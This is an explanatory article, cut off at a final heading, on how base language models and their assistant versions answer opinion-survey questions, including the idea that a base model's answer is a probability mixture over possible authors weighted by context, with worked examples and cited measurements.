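# Whose view a base language model expresses when it answers a survey question

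## Base models, assistants and survey questions

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training is called a base model. In the second stage, called post-training, they train it on example conversations and reward good replies until it behaves as an assistant. The chatbots that the public uses are made this way.

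Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked both base models and assistants questions from opinion surveys. Some want to know which opinions the models pass on to users, while others hope to simulate human respondents cheaply. Both groups compare the models' answers with people's answers, which only makes sense if they can say whose view a model's answer represents.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same unfinished sentences to the base version of Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 8B and to the assistant that Meta built from it. One of them, "Medicare for All would", amounts to a survey question about a proposal for universal public health insurance in the United States. The base model completed the sentence with "be a disaster for the American people" and then attacked the Democrats. The assistant explained what the proposal contains and took no side.

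If an assistant expresses anyone's view, the obvious candidate is the assistant persona, the character whose lines the model writes whenever it answers a user. This character may not hold views at all, but a company decided what it should be like, and it is meant to be the same in every conversation. For the base model there is no obvious candidate. When Tam gave it the words "Abortion access in America should be", it continued "a right, not a privilege" and complained of counties without an abortion provider. After "The ACLU fights for", it wrote in the first person plural, as if it were the American Civil Liberties Union. The same model wrote as a conservative on health insurance, a progressive on abortion and an organisation. One proposal is that a base model's answer averages over the authors who might be writing, with the preceding text determining how much each one counts. Testing this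 takes more than single continuations, because they don't show how often the base model would have defended Medicare for All instead.

### How developers make a base model and an assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection of text, the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. To generate text, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. The context is all the text the model has before its answer, including the wording and layout of a question.

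This objective favours a good guess at what this particular writer will put next, not a true statement or a consistent opinion as such. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a speech by Barack Obama well requires a model of Obama, and that continuing a web forum discussion requires models of the people taking part.

Whose writing a base model learns from depends on its training corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the corpus for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its main part has 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1% of them, academic documents 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, and nearly all of the rest is mathematical or scientific text. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04%. The developers kept only English web pages. Political opinion is a small share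 of the corpus, though still a large amount of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 474,000 documents from the corpus, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify them. The models classed 3.84% as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. The remainder had no political content or no evident lean.

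Other models wrote some of the text that base models learn from. Olmo 3's base training ends with further, smaller stages, and one of these, of 100 billion tokens, contains a good deal of such text. About 8% of that stage is worked reasoning, 6% is instructions with replies, and another 6% is multiple-choice questions that an OpenAI model made from Reddit discussions. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the training data for Alibaba's Qwen3 models contains 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and earlier Qwen models produced trillions of these, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. A present-day base model has therefore learned from plenty of assistant-style text before post-training begins, so the distinction between base models and assistants is less clear than the definitions suggest.

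Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the replies in a set of example conversations. Developers then often show it pairs of replies, one marked as better, and train it to favour the better one. Many add reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that earn a high score. The choice of example conversations can change the opinions a model expresses, whether or not developers intend it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one small Llama 3 base model separately on two collections and tracked its answers to questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" With WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training.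 With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the probability of a neutral stance hardly changed, while that of a supportive stance rose by 15 points. These shifts match the stances in the collections, where 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Post-training also tends to narrow the range of answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave models 96 requests such as "Name a tree" and measured the spread of the replies in bits. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the spread was 3.19 bits in the base model, about what nine equally likely answers would give. It fell to 1.35 bits after fine-tuning and 1.09 by the end of post-training, or roughly two equally likely answers. Part of the drop comes from the model learning to give an answer at all, since a base model may well continue "Name a tree" with something that is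 not a tree. On political questions, answers also shift towards the middle. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models on politicians' social media posts. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B to 22.1% in the assistant, and Llama and Qwen models moved in the same direction.

### Reading an answer off a base model

A base model continues text, so to survey one, a researcher has to write a text whose natural continuation is an answer, and then match the model's continuation to one of the survey's options.

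The method that needs less computation uses the letters of the options. The researcher prints the question with its options marked A to D, ends on a cue such as "My choice is Letter:", and records the probability of each letter as the next token. These probabilities do not add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to every other token. Suppose the four letters get 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. This is the model's answer distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to one question in one context. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to nine models, using 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It left the option of refusing to answer out of the division and compared refusals separately.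 The division hides the probability given to other tokens, which is 0.40 in the example above. A model that puts only 2% of its probability on the four letters can end up with the same answer distribution as one that puts 98% there.

The other method has the model write out an answer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) presented each question as an interview transcript that ends where the participant would answer a question such as "How would you describe your household's financial situation?" They had each base model complete every transcript 100 times. A second language model, the judge, then matched each completion to one of the survey's options or marked it as unusable, and the shares of the options form the answer distribution. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a similar two-step procedure, in which the sorting model has to determine whether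 a statement expresses a preference for exactly one option.

Sampling introduces errors that the letter method avoids. With 100 completions, a share near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points. The judge is also fallible, and agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 test cases. Between 13% and 21% of the base models' completions were unusable, depending on the model. Dropping them biases the result unless they would have split like the others, a problem pollsters also face with people who hang up.

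Still, Grief-Albert and colleagues had a reason to prefer free text. Letters bring their own biases, such as a pull towards certain positions in the list, and with the letter method their largest Qwen3 base model came out scarcely closer to the public than an even spread over the options. Assistants present a further difficulty because, according to *My Answer is C* (2024), first-token probabilities do not match the answers that instruction-tuned models go on to write. The letter method also gives the model the options that human respondents choose from, while the interview transcript leaves them out, so the two methods can produce different answer distributions even when both are applied correctly.

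### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Once people's answers and the model's are both distributions over the same options, one can measure how far apart they are. Take the model's distribution from above and an invented public:

| Option | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Not too much | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
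| Not at all | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|, where H(i) is the share of people who chose option i and M(i) is the probability the model gives it. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Here it is 0.20, so matching the people's answers would require moving a fifth of the model's probability from "A great deal" to other options. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale each portion moves, which in this example gives 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.50.

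The choice between total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can matter. If everybody in a population answered "A great deal", a model that always said "A fair amount" and a model that always said "Not at all" would both be at a total variation distance of 1, even though the first model's answer is closer. Santurkar and colleagues used Wasserstein distance for that reason. Grief-Albert and colleagues provide a baseline for judging whether a model is close to the public. On 59 Pew questions about economic matters, each with four options, assigning 0.25 to every option gives an average total variation distance of 0.251 from the American public's real answers, so a model at that distance does no better than someone who knows nothing about the question.

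### What a poll estimates

The human figures in the comparison estimate what share of a defined population would choose each answer at a certain time. The 59 questions just mentioned come from a survey that Pew ran from 16 to 29 September 2019 to estimate what adults in the United States thought at the time. Pollsters draw respondents from a sampling frame, a list or procedure that gives members of the population a known chance of selection. They then weight the answers, because some groups respond more readily than others. Santurkar and colleagues write the result as D(q) = Σ wₕ F(h, q), where F(h, q) is the choice of respondent h on question q and the weights wₕ add up to 1.

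Suppose people over fifty make up 45% of the population but 60% of a survey's respondents. If 70% of the older respondents and 40% of the younger ones say yes, the raw figure is 58% yes. Counting each older respondent as 0.75 of a person and each younger one as 1.375 restores the population's proportions and lowers the estimate to 53.5%.

A text corpus has neither a sampling frame nor weights of this kind. The number of documents a person contributes ranges from none, for someone who never writes online, to thousands, for someone who has posted every day for ten years. The corpus includes press releases and advertisements as well as personal letters, and its texts were written over many years rather than in a particular fortnight.

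Developers repeat some kinds of text and reduce others to improve a model's test results, not to represent a population. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures of topics and sources, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results on a set of test tasks. This greatly increased the share of pages on science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they repeated the best-rated pages up to seven times. The program that rated the pages was trained with chatbot conversations among its examples of good text. Nobody in this process checked whether groups such as widows or Texans were represented in proportion to their share of the population. If a base model's answers come close to a poll's results, the agreement needs an explanation, because the way developers assemble a corpus doesn't guarantee it.

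### Which base models outsiders can study

Research on base models depends on what companies and institutes release. Grief-Albert and colleagues used matched pairs of base model and assistant from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 has no public base version. Alibaba publishes the parameters of its models but not the corpus, so outsiders can question a Qwen3 base model but can't look up what it learned from. The Allen Institute has published both the corpus of Olmo 3 and versions of the model from each stage of training, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers can also study base versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.

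In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues could still include base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs in their comparison, but the leading commercial developers no longer release base versions of their best models. Grief-Albert and colleagues say this is why they cannot tell whether their results hold at that scale. The developers do have such base models internally. For example, Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, print a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, but an outsider could not give that model a Pew questionnaire.

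## The answer as a mixture over possible authors

The words "Medicare for All would" do not settle who is writing. They could open a senator's press release, a nurse's blog post or a student's essay, and each would go on differently. The proposal that a base model averages over such authors comes down to one line of elementary probability:

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c), with the sum running over all possible authors z

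Here u is an answer, c is the context, and z is an author, meaning whoever or whatever could have produced the text: a person, a fictional character, an institution or a program. The author weight p(z | c) is the probability that z is the author given the context, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that z gives the answer u in this context is p(u | c, z). Multiplying the two gives the probability that z is the author and answers u. Only one author wrote the text, so adding these products over all possible authors gives the total probability of u. An answer distribution of this form is a mixture over authors.

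Suppose that a context leaves three groups of authors in play, with these invented numbers:

| Group | Author weight | Share who agree | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.2 | 30% | 0.06 |
| Mixture | 1.0 | | 0.58 |

The mixture's agreement rate is 58%, but no group agrees at that rate, and the nearest group rate is 40%. A researcher who took 58% for somebody's opinion would infer weak majority support, when the figure comes from one group that mostly agrees and two that mostly don't. If another context changed the weights to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, agreement would fall to 43% even though no author had changed their mind. The researcher also couldn't tell from the figure that there were three groups, since a single author who agrees 58% of the time would produce the same number.

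### Why training pushes a model towards the mixture

The formula holds for any guess about an unsigned text. It applies to base models because their training objective penalises them by −log p for each token that actually came next.

Suppose the context occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by "agree" 58 times and by "disagree" 42 times. A model that gives "agree" the probability q then has an average loss of −0.58 ln q − 0.42 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest, at 0.68, when q matches the corpus frequency of 0.58. It is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.81 at q = 0.8. At q = 0.99 it rises to 1.94, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on the majority answer is penalized heavily on the 42 disagreeing passages. Statisticians call a loss that is minimized by predicting the true probabilities a proper scoring rule.

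The same reasoning applies to the whole corpus. The average loss, or cross-entropy, is the entropy of the corpus, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p̂ ‖ p_θ), which measures how far the model's probabilities p_θ are from the corpus frequencies p̂. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The corpus frequencies are already a mixture. Some of the 58 agreeing passages came from the first group, some from the second and some from the third, so each group counts in proportion to the number of such passages it wrote. A model that matches the frequencies reproduces this mixture, even though the training text has no author labels.

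This argument holds only if the model has enough parameters and training to match the frequencies in the corpus, and if the corpus contains the prompt often enough to have frequencies to match. A survey question with its options and a cue for the answer may never occur there in that form. Then the loss does not directly determine the answer. The model's probabilities depend on what it learned from more or less similar text, so two models with equal loss can assign different probabilities. This applies to nearly every prompt that a researcher writes.

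### How the idea developed

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the argument on a corpus small enough to check, an imaginary encyclopedia with equal numbers of three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels.

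Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the one-third share each type had in its corpus. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so Andreas saw no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe any given proposition.

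Andreas described a similar process for real text. A writer from some population has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. A language model learns a smoothed version of the resulting distribution of utterances. It starts uncommitted to any set of beliefs, and each word narrows the range of beliefs the writer might hold. If "The best evidence that rutabagas are" happens to continue with "sentient", the model must predict what else a person with that belief would think in order to produce a plausible next sentence.

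Andreas acknowledged that real models don't fully match this description. An OpenAI model of the time continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that she had always made it when the narrator was a child. No coherent author would write both sentences, so a mixture over coherent authors would not produce them together.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the failure is evidence about the student, not the laws. The essay separates the simulator, the trained model, from the simulacra, the characters and processes that appear in its text, and attributes beliefs and goals to the simulacra. By this reasoning, a survey answer obtained in one context is evidence about one simulacrum, or a range of them, and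 attributing it to the model is a category mistake.

The essay also criticizes the picture of "a distribution of agents which are selected by the prompt". Most prompts that lead to coherent text never occur in the training data. A model that has learned how language fits together can combine familiar elements into people and situations that no document describes. If that is right, the sum in the formula must include authors who never existed but could have written the text.

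Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) based their version of this idea on role play in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They described a chatbot as holding many possible characters in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player chooses an object at the start and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot playing the first role doesn't choose an object and only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects, but several usually remain when the guesser gives up and asks what the object was.

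A user can check this by regenerating the last reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. The network computes the same probabilities whenever it reads the same text, so if the earlier text had fixed a particular object, that object should appear every time. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that letting the chatbot record an object in notes hidden from the user would easily avoid this. Many current assistants could do so in the hidden reasoning they write before replying. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a web application based on the example, meant to teach students that a chatbot has not "thought of" anything. It likens the game to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object is settled only as the questions are asked.

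In a survey, the author takes the place of the hidden object. When Tam's base model was given "Medicare for All would", those four words did not determine whether the author was a conservative. The model then wrote "be a disaster", which made a conservative author likely and led to the attack on the Democrats. A second run could have supported the policy instead.

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to opinion polls in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They wrote that a model's completion encodes "a mixture of voices from human authors", and they placed a first-person life story before each survey to narrow the mixture. The story still left some traits uncertain, such as income when the narrator never mentioned it, so they asked each demographic question several times and recorded a probability for every possible trait.

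### Persona Mixture Models and their test

The most explicit statement of the claim comes from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They call a model that reproduces the distribution of human speakers a Persona Mixture Model and argue that base models are the nearest thing to one at present. Earlier in the year, Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, had used the name "Human–Language Mixture Model" for the same concept. The z in their formula is finer than a person. It stands for a speaker in a particular state, with certain emotions, beliefs and goals, so the same woman counts as one author when she is angry and another when she is bored. Since such states vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum:

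p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz

The star marks the true distribution of what people say. Kang and colleagues need two approximations to get from that distribution to a model's output. The model has to be close to its corpus, which training aims for, and the corpus has to be representative of people, which they state as an assumption. The second approximation is weaker for survey research because nobody drew the corpus as a sample of a population.

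They tested whether a model finds human replies as predictable, on average, as its own. It should if it has learned the distribution of human replies, because both kinds of reply are then draws from the same distribution. They measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 13 is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones.

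The contexts came from five collections of English conversations. Reddit discussions and two sets of chats between people and chatbots, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, supplied 1,024 contexts each. Another 807 and 306 came from two sets in which people carry out a task together, such as planning a trip. Kang and colleagues had base models and the corresponding assistants write the next human turn eight times for each context. The base models received only the conversation so far, while the assistants also received an instruction to simulate the user. For six pairs of models, the perplexities on Reddit were:

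| Model | Base, human text | Base, own text | Assistant, human text | Assistant, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 23.3 | 129.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

When the Qwen3 8B assistant writes, its uncertainty about each token is equivalent to a choice among about four equally likely options. For text written by people, that number is over thirty times higher. The two figures differ by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 for the base models, and they are also close for the Mistral assistant, at 13.4 and 10.4.

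Kang and colleagues describe the base models as showing "near-parity", which is generous, because all six had higher perplexity on their own text than on human text. The gap is wider on WildChat, where the Mistral base model's perplexity was 3.6 on human text and 9.0 on its own. Two of the assistants, Llama and Mistral, show the same pattern on that collection. Equal perplexities would not prove much on their own, since a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have the same perplexity on all text. The perplexity on human text therefore matters as well, and the base model predicted human text better than its assistant did in all thirty comparisons (six pairs on five collections).

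Two further measures are based on the generated replies themselves. The first, MAUVE, sorts human and generated replies into clusters by meaning and compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means the sets are indistinguishable. On Reddit, the base models scored 0.96 or 0.97 and the assistants between 0.41 and 0.90. By the second measure, the eight replies to one context amounted to 6.2 to 6.5 distinct ones for the base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for the assistants. In one trip-planning conversation, the simulated traveller has a private list of wishes, and the other person opens by asking how they are. The human traveller and the base model returned the greeting, while the assistant immediately asked for places that were careful about COVID and had outdoor seating.

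In the two sets of task conversations, however, the base models' MAUVE scores were only 0.46 to 0.71, and on one set both Qwen2.5 assistants scored slightly higher than their base models. The fit to human text evidently depends on the kind of conversation, as expected if the argument holds only for contexts like those in the corpus.

### What would make the claim informative

These measurements show that base models imitate the overall distribution of human replies fairly well, but not that the distribution is made up of authors. The formula alone cannot show this either, because one can write any answer distribution as a mixture. For example, a model that agrees 58% of the time is equivalent to a mixture of one author who always agrees, with weight 0.58, and another who never does, with weight 0.42. The claim that the model mixes authors therefore has content only if something other than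 the model's answer determines who the authors are or how much weight they get.

Polls can provide the authors' answers. If separate surveys put the three groups' agreement at 80%, 40% and 30%, any mixture of them lies between 30% and 80%, so a model that agrees 90% of the time is not such a mixture. A researcher can also test the mixture by keeping the weights fixed from one question to the next. If the groups' rates on a second question are 10%, 50% and 90%, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 predict 38% agreement. Because the three weights add up to 1, only two are free, so answers to two questions are generally enough to calculate them, and the answer to a third can show that they are wrong. But each question is part of the context and may change the weights, so the test is fairest when the questions are similar in wording and subject.

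A stricter check follows the model's predictions as answers accumulate. Suppose one author from the three groups answers a series of similar questions and agrees each time at their group's rate. The probability of agreement is 58% at first. If the first answer is "agree", the author is more likely to belong to the first group, and the probability for the next answer rises to 66.6%. If it is "disagree", the probability falls to 46.2%. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 0.58 × 0.666 + 0.42 × 0.462 = 0.58. The expected change in the prediction is therefore zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property.

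Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) show in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that any consistent Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the data carries no information. They tested whether language models have it when they predict further data points from a data set in the context. They found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should have. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

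That result is evidence against the simplest version of the mixture claim, in which fixed types of author each answer at a fixed rate. It is weaker evidence against the general claim, because the experiments were not about opinions and real authors do not answer at fixed rates. Someone who has agreed with five statements in a row may start looking for one to reject, and a mixture over people like that need not have the martingale property.

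The mixture can also be wrong because the model attributes the wrong answers to each author. Kang and colleagues report that base models have trouble leaving out knowledge that a particular speaker would lack. The models make typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. In simulated personality questionnaires, traits also correlate more strongly than they do among real respondents. Even with correct weights on the authors, the answer distribution would therefore be wrong, because the simulated authors are better informed and more stereotypical than real ones.

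### Authors who are not people

Much of what a model learns to predict is nobody's opinion. *Simulators* gives the example of the year in a timestamp, which reports a fact and serves no one's goals. Andreas grants that automated processes produce part of any corpus. Log files and price lists are examples. Other texts have more than one author. A novelist decides what a character thinks, and a newspaper editor decides which of a voter's remarks to print, so an interview reflects the editor's choice as well as the voter's view.

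Answer keys matter most for surveys. In an exam with solutions, the letter after a multiple-choice question marks the correct option, regardless of what the test-takers believed. A survey question with options from A to D looks much like an exam question. If a quarter of the author weight goes to an answer key that always marks "agree", the 58% in the example becomes 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 = 68.5%, and the extra 10.5 points don't reflect anyone's opinion.

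The Olmo 3 corpus contains a lot of this kind of text. In Ettinger and colleagues' table for the 100-billion-token stage after the main training, the sources labelled as synthetic add up to 57.5%. They include the multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions, which come to about 100 million documents. A Qwen model wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. For mathematics, the developers generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 existing ones. This stage is far smaller than the main training. But the developers held such material back for the later stages partly because it has an outsized effect on test results, and a multiple-choice survey resembles those tests.

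Machine-written text also enters through ordinary web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from the web archive Common Crawl, which also supplied most of Olmo 3's corpus. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate combines two detection programs and corrects for the errors of each. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies about 11% at that time. Olmo 3's web pages go up to the end of 2024, so they contain less such text than a corpus collected today. The share is higher in English than in other languages, and higher on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and private individuals (27.5%), than on the most central ones (11.6%).

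If a base model learns from these pages, its possible authors include earlier AI assistants. The formula still holds, since an author may be a program, but its sum no longer covers only people. A pollster would want to exclude the programs but couldn't do so from the answer distribution alone.

Human authors who write more get more weight in the mixture. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom ten write 100 documents each and the other 990 write one each. The ten prolific writers are 1% of the people but produce 50.3% of the documents. If 80% of them agree with some statement and 40% of the others do, then 40.4% of the people agree, but 60.1% of the documents are by people who agree. A model that fits this corpus perfectly will overestimate agreement among the people by almost twenty points.

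Developers change these weights again when they clean the data. For Olmo 3, they removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the web documents at that stage, and then near-copies. A press release posted on 500 websites therefore counts about once, but a blogger's 500 different posts all remain in the data. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups end up with too much or too little weight in a base model.

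### Whether the network contains separate authors

The formula describes a model's output, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same output. With a large enough corpus, a table of how often each continuation follows each context would give exactly the mixture probabilities without representing any authors. Shanahan and colleagues declined to say whether a network represents its characters internally.

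However, a table has no entry for a new context, and base models often handle new contexts. To do that well, a model has to infer something about the writer from the text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The value of a single unit in the network was enough to tell positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

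That unit tracks one trait that millions of reviewers share and does not represent any individual reviewer. If large base models work similarly, an author in the formula corresponds to a combination of traits such as mood, politics and education. A model could then assign weight to combinations that few or no real people have, and its answers would include those that such people would give.

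## How the context changes who is speaking

Each sentence before a survey question is evidence about who is writing, so adding text to the context changes the author weights. Bayes' rule gives the new ones. When a sentence s follows the context c, the weight of author z becomes

p(z | c, s) = p(s | c, z) · p(z | c) / Σ p(s | c, z′) · p(z′ | c), with the sum running over all possible authors z′

Each author's new weight is their old weight multiplied by the probability that they would write the sentence, divided by the sum of these products across all authors so that the weights add up to 1.

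Take the three invented groups from the last section, which agree with a statement at rates of 80%, 40% and 30%. Suppose the second group is four times as likely as the others to write a certain sentence at this point:

| Group | Old weight | Probability of the sentence | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
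| Total | 1.0 | | 0.019 | 1.00 |

With the new weights, agreement is 0.26 × 80% + 0.63 × 40% + 0.11 × 30%, or about 49%. It was 58% before the sentence, though the agreement rate within each group is unchanged. The sentence was improbable from any group, but only the ratios between the probabilities affect the weights. A second sentence with the same probabilities would raise the second group's weight to 0.87 and lower agreement to 43%, and a third would raise the weight to 0.96 and lower agreement to 41%. This calculation assumes the sentences are independent once the author's group is known. In real text, someone who has mentioned their church once will probably mention it again, so the second mention should change the weights less than the first.

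A sentence in the context changes the weight on each group only if some groups are more likely than others to write it. Such a sentence can change the answer a lot even if it is unrelated to the question. For example, a remark about the start of deer season makes a rural author more likely, which can shift the answer to a question about health insurance.

Context can also change the other factor in the mixture formula, the answer a given author would give. The same woman may be more guarded with a pollster than with her sister. We therefore can't tell from a shift in a model's answers whether the author weights changed or the authors' answers did. Experiments can show that the answers shift, and sometimes whether they move closer to those of the people who would plausibly have written the context.

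### Language, source, date and platform

The language of a text is a strong clue to who wrote it, since few people outside Greece and Cyprus write in Greek. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 instruction-tuned models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour of a position, ten against and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones on the scale between them. Language, topic and model together explained only 12% of the variation in where the neutral passages fell. Language accounted for 62% of that share and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the remaining variation came from the wording of the individual prompts.

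If this happened because Greek prompts lead the models to imitate Greek authors, the neutral points should follow the values of each language's speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues looked for such a match and found none beyond chance. They did find that the models resembled one another, with the average pattern of ten models correlating at 0.61 with that of the eleventh. This resemblance could come from the text available in each language, but it could also come from the translated phrases, since every model received the same ones and an odd translation would affect them all alike. None of the 11 was a base model, so the study is at best indirect evidence about author weights.

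A base model's answers can depend on the apparent source of the text. Developers normally remove a page's web address before training, so the model has to infer the publisher. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They then tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model on common-sense questions. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 53.6% after the address of the forum 4chan and 60.9% after that of a trivia website. The parameters were the same each time, so the model could produce many of the right answers but gave them less often when the context suggested a source less likely to contain them.

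A base model with normal training responds less to web addresses than one trained with them. When Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of ten tests, the normally trained model's average score went from 55.7% to 55.8%. Wikipedia's address did make this model's text less toxic, but the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained base models of 1.5 billion parameters with other labels, including a page's topic and format. A fitting label raised accuracy on common-sense questions from 42.6% to 46.0%. A base model evidently can use a label of origin, particularly if its training text carried such labels. Neither study tested opinions, so the effect of a source on a base model's survey answers remains an inference.

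Specifying a year in the prompt has had less effect. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results in which people in one country had answered the same question in two different years. In Bangladesh, for example, the share who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. The study asked six models, none of them a base model, to estimate what share of the country would choose each option in each year. Where opinion had clearly changed, both estimates were closer to the same one of the two results in 80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Each estimate was closer to its own year's result in only 9% to 15% of pairs. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found a similar pattern in four leading assistants across 40 countries. The assistants placed most countries near their latest surveyed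 position, typically some years behind it, and reproduced only part of the change over two decades.

In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) had 15 models predict the results of 3,918 polls from Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo, with and without background information. Half of the polls were translations of the other half. On average, leaving out the description of the platform lowered the models' scores by 5.1%, and leaving out what was going on at the time lowered them by 1.5%. The platform descriptions gave more than the site's name; one stated that 58% of Reddit's users are American and 46% have a college education. The models were assistants or versions fine-tuned on survey data.

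All three studies use estimation, meaning they ask a model to state what share of a population would give each answer. An assistant can reason from a date or a platform as a fact while still speaking as the assistant persona. A base model that continues a forum post from 1996 should write as someone from 1996, but none of the three studies tests this. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that their base models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025 but had to match a 2019 survey. They leave open whether such a model reproduces one period's opinions or blends several.

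### Context that should not matter

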